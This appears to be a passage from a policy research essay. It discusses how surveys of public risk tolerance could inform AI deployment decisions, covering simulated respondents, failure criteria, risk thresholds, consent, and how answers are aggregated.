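With about 250 people in each half, the study could detect a difference in support of roughly 12 percentage points. Testing whether deliberation changed the response to risk would take many more people.

### Simulated respondents

Some researchers now ask language models to answer surveys as if they were particular people. This is much cheaper than recruiting 2,200 respondents and can produce plausible results. For example, *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a study of laptops in which a model's estimates of willingness to pay for storage and memory were 64% to 90% of the human figures.

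*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant test. It used five language models to repeat six published conjoint studies on subjects such as immigration and climate agreements. Each simulated person had the characteristics of a real respondent and saw the same options.

| What the researchers compared | How the simulated answers performed |
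|---|---|
| How often people chose options with each feature | Close to the human data in every test |
| Whether a feature made an option more or less popular | Usually right |
| The size of each feature's effect | Often wrong by as much as a typical human effect |
| Individual choices | Failed in every test |

The success in the first row means little. Each feature's share of the chosen options depends heavily on how often the feature appears, so even a program that tossed a coin would come close to people's results. Suppose people choose safety over innovation by 56% to 44%, as in Lundgren and Tallberg's study, and the program splits evenly. The gap between the two would be about 0.04 on Hung and colleagues' distance measure, far below their limit of 0.3.

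The errors in effect size are more serious for AI risk, because they would distort a trade-off rate as hypothetical bias can. The results also often differed between models by more than sampling error would explain, so someone could get a different estimate of public opinion by choosing a different model.

Hung and colleagues deliberately used older or cheaper models, such as GPT-4o, so their results don't show what the best current models can do. But the published studies may have been in the models' training data, which would have made the task easier. Size alone may not help much. In *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models*, Wang (2025) simulated choices about home energy and found that larger cloud-based models did not consistently beat smaller local ones.

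Simulated people may also be too alike. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, researchers had language models play patients seeking medical advice. In 26 of 30 scenarios, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. In a preference survey, the same uniformity would hide the minority who refuse any added risk of catastrophe.

Human answers can make simulated respondents more accurate. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a model's estimates of willingness to pay are often inaccurate or even have the wrong sign, but training it on human choices about similar products corrects the sign and gives roughly the right size. In two conjoint studies, combining real and simulated choices also made the estimates 25% to 80% more efficient. Both approaches need human data on the subject, and hardly any exist for AI catastrophe.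 Developers also train their models in how to discuss AI risk, which might affect the simulated answers. For now, simulated respondents are useful for finding confusing questions and testing the analysis code before the pilot, but their votes should not count towards public support.

Language models could also help write the survey. Brauner argues that researchers can't delegate the choice of attributes to a model, because it depends on a theory of what matters. A model's list of attributes for an AI delay might include speed, cost and safety but omit foreign developers. Brauner is more positive about using a model to turn fixed packages into short descriptions or pictures, provided that researchers check the results and publish the prompts. A trial with 55 people used generated pictures of care robots, but it didn't compare them with material made by people.

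Automatically generated descriptions could especially bias a survey about catastrophe. If the text for the riskier package were more vivid, people would respond partly to the style. Brauner suggests generating several versions of each description and assigning them at random, but a plain table would be safer for this survey.

### Registering the plan and reporting the results

Before collecting the main data, researchers should publish the questionnaire, the analysis plan and the results that would count as failure. Johnston and colleagues mention this practice only in a footnote, as something others have advocated. It is especially valuable here because a government or campaign group with a stake in the answer could otherwise choose, from many possible analyses, the one that best suits its position.

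The table gives possible failure criteria. The thresholds are matters of judgement, and the pilot could help to set them.

| Result | What researchers should then not claim |
|---|---|
| Support is no higher when the delay removes 2 points of risk than when it removes none | That people support the delay because of the stated reduction in risk |
| Support does not differ significantly between the 1-point and 2-point versions | That the survey has found a usable trade-off rate |
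| More than 10% choose the dominated option | That respondents understood the tasks |
| Answers to the repeated task agree no more often than chance predicts | That individuals have stable preferences about the packages |
| Fewer than half believe the government will consider the results | That the survey predicts a real vote |

Johnston and colleagues say that no single test should decide whether a survey is valid. Under these criteria, a failed test therefore limits particular claims instead of disqualifying the whole survey. For example, if a survey failed the second test, researchers could still report that 60% supported the delay in every version, but they couldn't tell the government how much longer people would wait for a larger cut in risk.

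For the final report, researchers can use DIRECT, the checklist that Zhang and colleagues applied to studies of AI in health care. It covers seven areas, from the purpose of the study to the reporting of results. Such lists catch common omissions. *Stated preferences in the Iranian health system*, a review of 30 studies, found that a third did not explain how they calculated their sample size and only two let people reject all the options. Researchers should also publish the anonymised answers and the records of their interviews and pilot. Critics could then test whether the result depends on who was excluded or which model the researchers used.

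## From survey estimates to a deployment decision

Suppose a survey passes its tests and gives a trade-off rate of five years of delay per percentage point of catastrophe risk. Officials could put that rate into a cost-benefit analysis, use the survey to set a limit on acceptable risk, or cite it as evidence that the public consents to a decision. Each use needs its own argument, and a result good enough for one may be useless for another.

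### Adding up costs and benefits

In a cost-benefit analysis, officials add up a policy's benefits to everyone it affects and subtract its costs to them. If the public would wait five years to remove one point of risk, a rule that removes half a point is worth a wait of up to 2.5 years, so a rule that requires a one-year delay would pass. The main argument for using the public's rate is Carson's point that officials who ignore it will apply their own. Shulman and Thornley add that governments already make many decisions with this kind of analysis.

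In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), the philosopher Mark Sagoff objects that people judge differently as citizens and as consumers. He asked students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few expected to visit the valley if it stayed wild, and many more would have gone there to ski, yet nearly all of them thought it wrong to build the resort. Sagoff saw this as a judgement about what the country should do, which others can answer with reasons but not with a price.

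Many answers about AI may be judgements of this type. Someone might choose a ten-year delay because they believe no company has the right to endanger everyone. The analysis would treat this as a willingness to wait ten years, though they might have given the same answer for one year or fifty. Asking people how they would vote partly meets Sagoff's objection, because it addresses them as citizens. But if they vote on principle, their answers still can't be used to estimate how long a delay they would accept for each percentage point of risk reduction.

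*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) considers cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under great uncertainty, partly because it handles public goods and unquantifiable harms badly. A survey could help value public goods, but it can't reduce the uncertainty about what a model will do.

### Setting a limit

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a company releasing a model accepts some risk, whether or not it has chosen a figure. They describe three ways regulators elsewhere have chosen a figure: studying the risks people take in everyday activities such as driving, weighing costs against benefits, and copying another industry's figure, which most seem to have done.

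| Activity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Flying in the United States | 1 in a billion per flight-hour for a failure that prevents safe flight and landing |
| Living near a British nuclear plant | Risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Accidents that kill 1,000 people, across industries and countries | From 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year |

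Copying regulators' limits would still leave a wide choice, since those in the last row differ by a factor of 100,000. Regulators also didn't design these rules for global disasters. The Dutch limit on the yearly probability of a nuclear accident that kills 10 × N people is 1 in 100,000, divided by N². For a million deaths, the limit is one in a million billion, and nobody could show that an AI model meets it.

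A survey could instead ask people for the maximum risk they would accept from AI itself, given its benefits. The strongest objection is that few respondents understand the technology. A good reply is that engineers can estimate how likely a model is to cause a disaster, while the public says what probability of disaster it will tolerate. People can set that limit without knowing how models are trained.

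Using survey answers to decide on deployment requires knowing what benefits the risk would bring. Half of the Australian sample refused a 1% risk in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. A risk limit based on that answer would be far too high for a model that only writes better software. Some philosophers would rely on informed preferences, what people would want if they knew the relevant facts. But surveys can't observe these directly, and researchers who claim to know them may be substituting their own. Deliberation may bring people's stated preferences closer to their informed ones.

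### Who is proposing limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues want companies to define risk limits first and use them to help set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards. Companies would rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because testing what a model can do is easier than estimating the chance of a disaster. Koessler and colleagues describe regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set risk limits and call for a discussion of what society will accept. They mention public consultation but not stated preference surveys.

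*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also opposes leaving limits to industry and recommends deliberation among many groups, including the communities most exposed to harm. Raman and colleagues think no benefit could justify a risk once it counts as intolerable, so a trade-off rate would matter only below that threshold. The public could still help decide where to set the threshold.

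A larger exercise, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), asked 166 experts how governments should choose. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings for some of the statements.

| Question | Answer | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| What should risk limits rest on? | Expert opinion | 0.63 |
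| | Limits in other industries | 0.61 |
| | Cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| | Risks people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |
| Who should provide input? | Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| | AI companies | 1.12 |
| | People most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| | The public | 0.66 |

The experts favoured input from the public, but less strongly than input from the companies. This is odd, because they also firmly agreed (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. Some participants worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. The questionnaire didn't ask about stated preferences. The experts' indifference to everyday behaviour may not extend to stated preferences, since people choose everyday risks such as driving.

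Schuett and colleagues also held a public consultation, but it can't show what the public thinks. Only 45 people took part, mostly by logging in to comment on a website, and they included Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's best-known AI researchers.

Later rules give public preferences no larger role. The EU's 2025 code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, according to a statement by its chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. They must decide in advance, which prevents them from relaxing the standard when a release is due. In their 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues still describe public input as a proposal from researchers.

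Companies' own limits are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 3% for defining its risk tolerance, because the company promised to avoid "severe harm" without stating a maximum probability or amount of damage. A draft American law proposed by Anthropic is more specific. According to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), it would let the government block a model only if the model put at least 50 people at risk of imminent serious harm or death, or threatened at least $1 billion of property. These figures come from a company that the law would regulate. Researchers could easily ask the public whether it would prefer a threshold of 5 people or 500.

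### Consent and the people nobody asked

Some regulators treat a risk as acceptable if the people who face it have agreed to it. That principle is attractive for AI because the people most exposed have little control over the danger. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For nearly all the risks, the experts rated users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable, but placed most of the responsibility for prevention on developers and governments. A developer that could show broad public acceptance of a risk would have a better case for imposing it than one that hadn't consulted anyone.

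However, a sample can't consent on behalf of everyone else. Unlike a patient who refuses an operation, a respondent who refuses the risk from a new model still faces it if the company goes ahead. Most of the people at risk would never receive the questionnaire. Koessler and colleagues note that AI could cause harm anywhere in the world, and a survey of Americans would represent only about 4% of the world's population.

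An AI catastrophe could kill people in other countries, but a delay could deprive them of a medicine that AI might have helped to discover. Their tolerance for risk may also differ. Raman and colleagues observe that damage a rich country could recover from might be catastrophic for a poorer one. Surveying more countries would help, but someone would have to decide how to combine the results. Counting every person equally would give China and India more than a third of the total weight, while counting every country equally would give a citizen of Iceland thousands of times the influence of a citizen of India.

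Future generations can't answer surveys. Respondents could try to speak for them, although people's views of extinction change considerably after a short reminder about the long term. Shulman and Thornley propose counting future generations only as far as present people will pay for their sake. That may be all that voters will support, but it doesn't show that future people's interests matter so little.

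For these reasons, a survey is better at showing that a developer lacks consent than that it has it. If most people refuse a risk even in return for generous benefits, a company can't plausibly claim that the public accepts it. But a majority's acceptance doesn't mean that the minority has agreed.

### When an average hides a conflict

Suppose researchers ask 100 people how long they would wait for each percentage point of risk removed:

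- 30 would wait six months.
- 25 would wait one year.
- 30 would wait four years.
- 15 refuse any avoidable risk, however long the wait.

The refusers have no finite rate, so the researchers record the longest wait in the survey, 50 years, for them. The government is considering a one-year delay that removes half a point of risk. The delay is worthwhile for anyone who would wait at least two years to remove one point.

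| How researchers combine the answers | Result | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wait per point | 9.1 years | Worthwhile |
| Mean wait per point, without the refusers | 1.9 years | Narrowly not worthwhile |
| Mean risk accepted to have AI a year sooner | 0.93 points | Not worthwhile |
| Median wait per point | 1 year | Not worthwhile |
| Majority vote | 45 for, 55 against | Rejected |

The first and third rows use the same answers from the same 100 people. Someone who would wait four years per point would accept a quarter of a point to have AI a year sooner, so each rate in the third row is the reciprocal of the rate in the first. But the refusers count as 50 in the first row and as zero in the third, so they dominate the first mean and have much less effect on the third. The first mean also depends on the researchers' arbitrary choice of the longest wait in the survey. If the longest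 wait had been 100 years, the mean would have been 16.6 years instead of 9.1.

Economists have reason to prefer a mean because it reflects how strongly people feel. If a few people would lose a great deal and many would gain slightly, a majority vote can approve a policy that does more harm than good. Cost-benefit analysis tests whether those who gain could compensate those who lose and still be better off. In this example, the test gives no answer if the government rejects the delay, since nothing would compensate the refusers.

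The median is equivalent whether researchers write the rate as years per point or points per year, and it doesn't depend on the number they assign to refusers. It agrees with the majority vote in this example because people care only about risk and delay. In a real vote, people judge the whole package. If ten of those who would wait one year per point also liked outside testing for its own sake, the delay would win 55 to 45, but the median rate would still be one year per point.

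Requiring everyone's agreement wouldn't resolve the conflict, because people who refuse the release would block it and people who are impatient for it would block the delay. The choice between a mean, a median and a vote is therefore political, and officials should make it before they see the results.

### Allowing for a tenfold error

An inaccurate rate can still be useful. Ziosi and colleagues mention robust decision making, a method from climate planning in which analysts test each option against many possible futures instead of relying on one forecast. A government could do the same with a survey result by checking whether its decision would change if the rate were badly wrong.

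Suppose the survey gives five years per percentage point, but the true rate could be ten times lower or higher, anywhere from 0.5 to 50 years. A delay is worthwhile if

cut in risk > length of delay ÷ trade-off rate.

For the survey results to support a one-year delay, the delay must cut risk by more than 2 points at the lowest rate (1 ÷ 0.5) or 0.02 points at the highest (1 ÷ 50). Even allowing for the possible error, the results therefore support a delay that cuts risk by more than 2 points and weigh against one that cuts it by less than 0.02 points. Between these figures, the answer depends on which rate is correct.

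| Length of delay | Supported if it cuts risk by more than | Rejected if it cuts risk by less than |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.23 points | 0.0023 points |
| One year | 2 points | 0.02 points |
| Ten years | 20 points | 0.2 points |

The last row shows that the rate can contribute little to a decision about a very long delay. Support would require cutting the risk by 20 percentage points, which is impossible if the risk is only 5% to begin with. The fact that 80% of Australians chose a ten-year delay would still be evidence for such a delay, but as a direct answer about one package rather than an estimate from the rate.

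Allowing for a tenfold error is a judgement, and not an especially pessimistic one, because scope neglect alone could make the rate for a small cut look 21 times as high as the rate for a large one. Better surveys would narrow the undecided range. If the error could be at most threefold, the survey would support a one-year delay that removed more than 0.6 points and count against one that removed less than about 0.07.

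Experts have to estimate how much the delay would reduce the risk, and they disagree widely. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to compare business as usual with a future in which governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective precautions. For dangerous capabilities, the average estimated chance of a catastrophe within five years fell from 21.5% to about 12%. If a year of testing reduced the risk by as much, the survey would clearly support the delay.

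Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030 according to Saeri and colleagues. Halving the risk would lower it by 0.005 to 0.175 percentage points. The survey results imply that the public would reject a one-year delay for the smallest reduction, but they don't show whether it would accept one for the largest. The same public preferences could therefore support the delay, oppose it or be inconclusive, depending on which experts the government believed.

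Part of this disagreement comes from definitions. The expert panel defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, while the threshold in one tournament was 800 million deaths. A trade-off rate applies only to the catastrophe that respondents read about. If they were told that one person in ten would die, applying their rate to the panel's estimate would greatly exaggerate the case for delay. The panel also didn't estimate the effect of a delay, and its members may have imagined different precautions.

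Officials could make the experts' task easier by asking only whether a year of testing would remove more than 2 points, less than 0.02 points, or something in between. They shouldn't rely on the developer for the answer. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey strongly agreed that companies may play down risks to stay below a limit, and a company could similarly avoid a delay by claiming that more testing would achieve almost nothing.

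If the answer falls in between, officials have to decide on other grounds, such as which mistake would be worse. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety when the possible harm is greater and harder to reverse. That favours delay, since a government can end a delay early but can't undo a catastrophe. The argument is weaker if the delay itself causes deaths, for example among people waiting for a treatment, because those can't be undone either.
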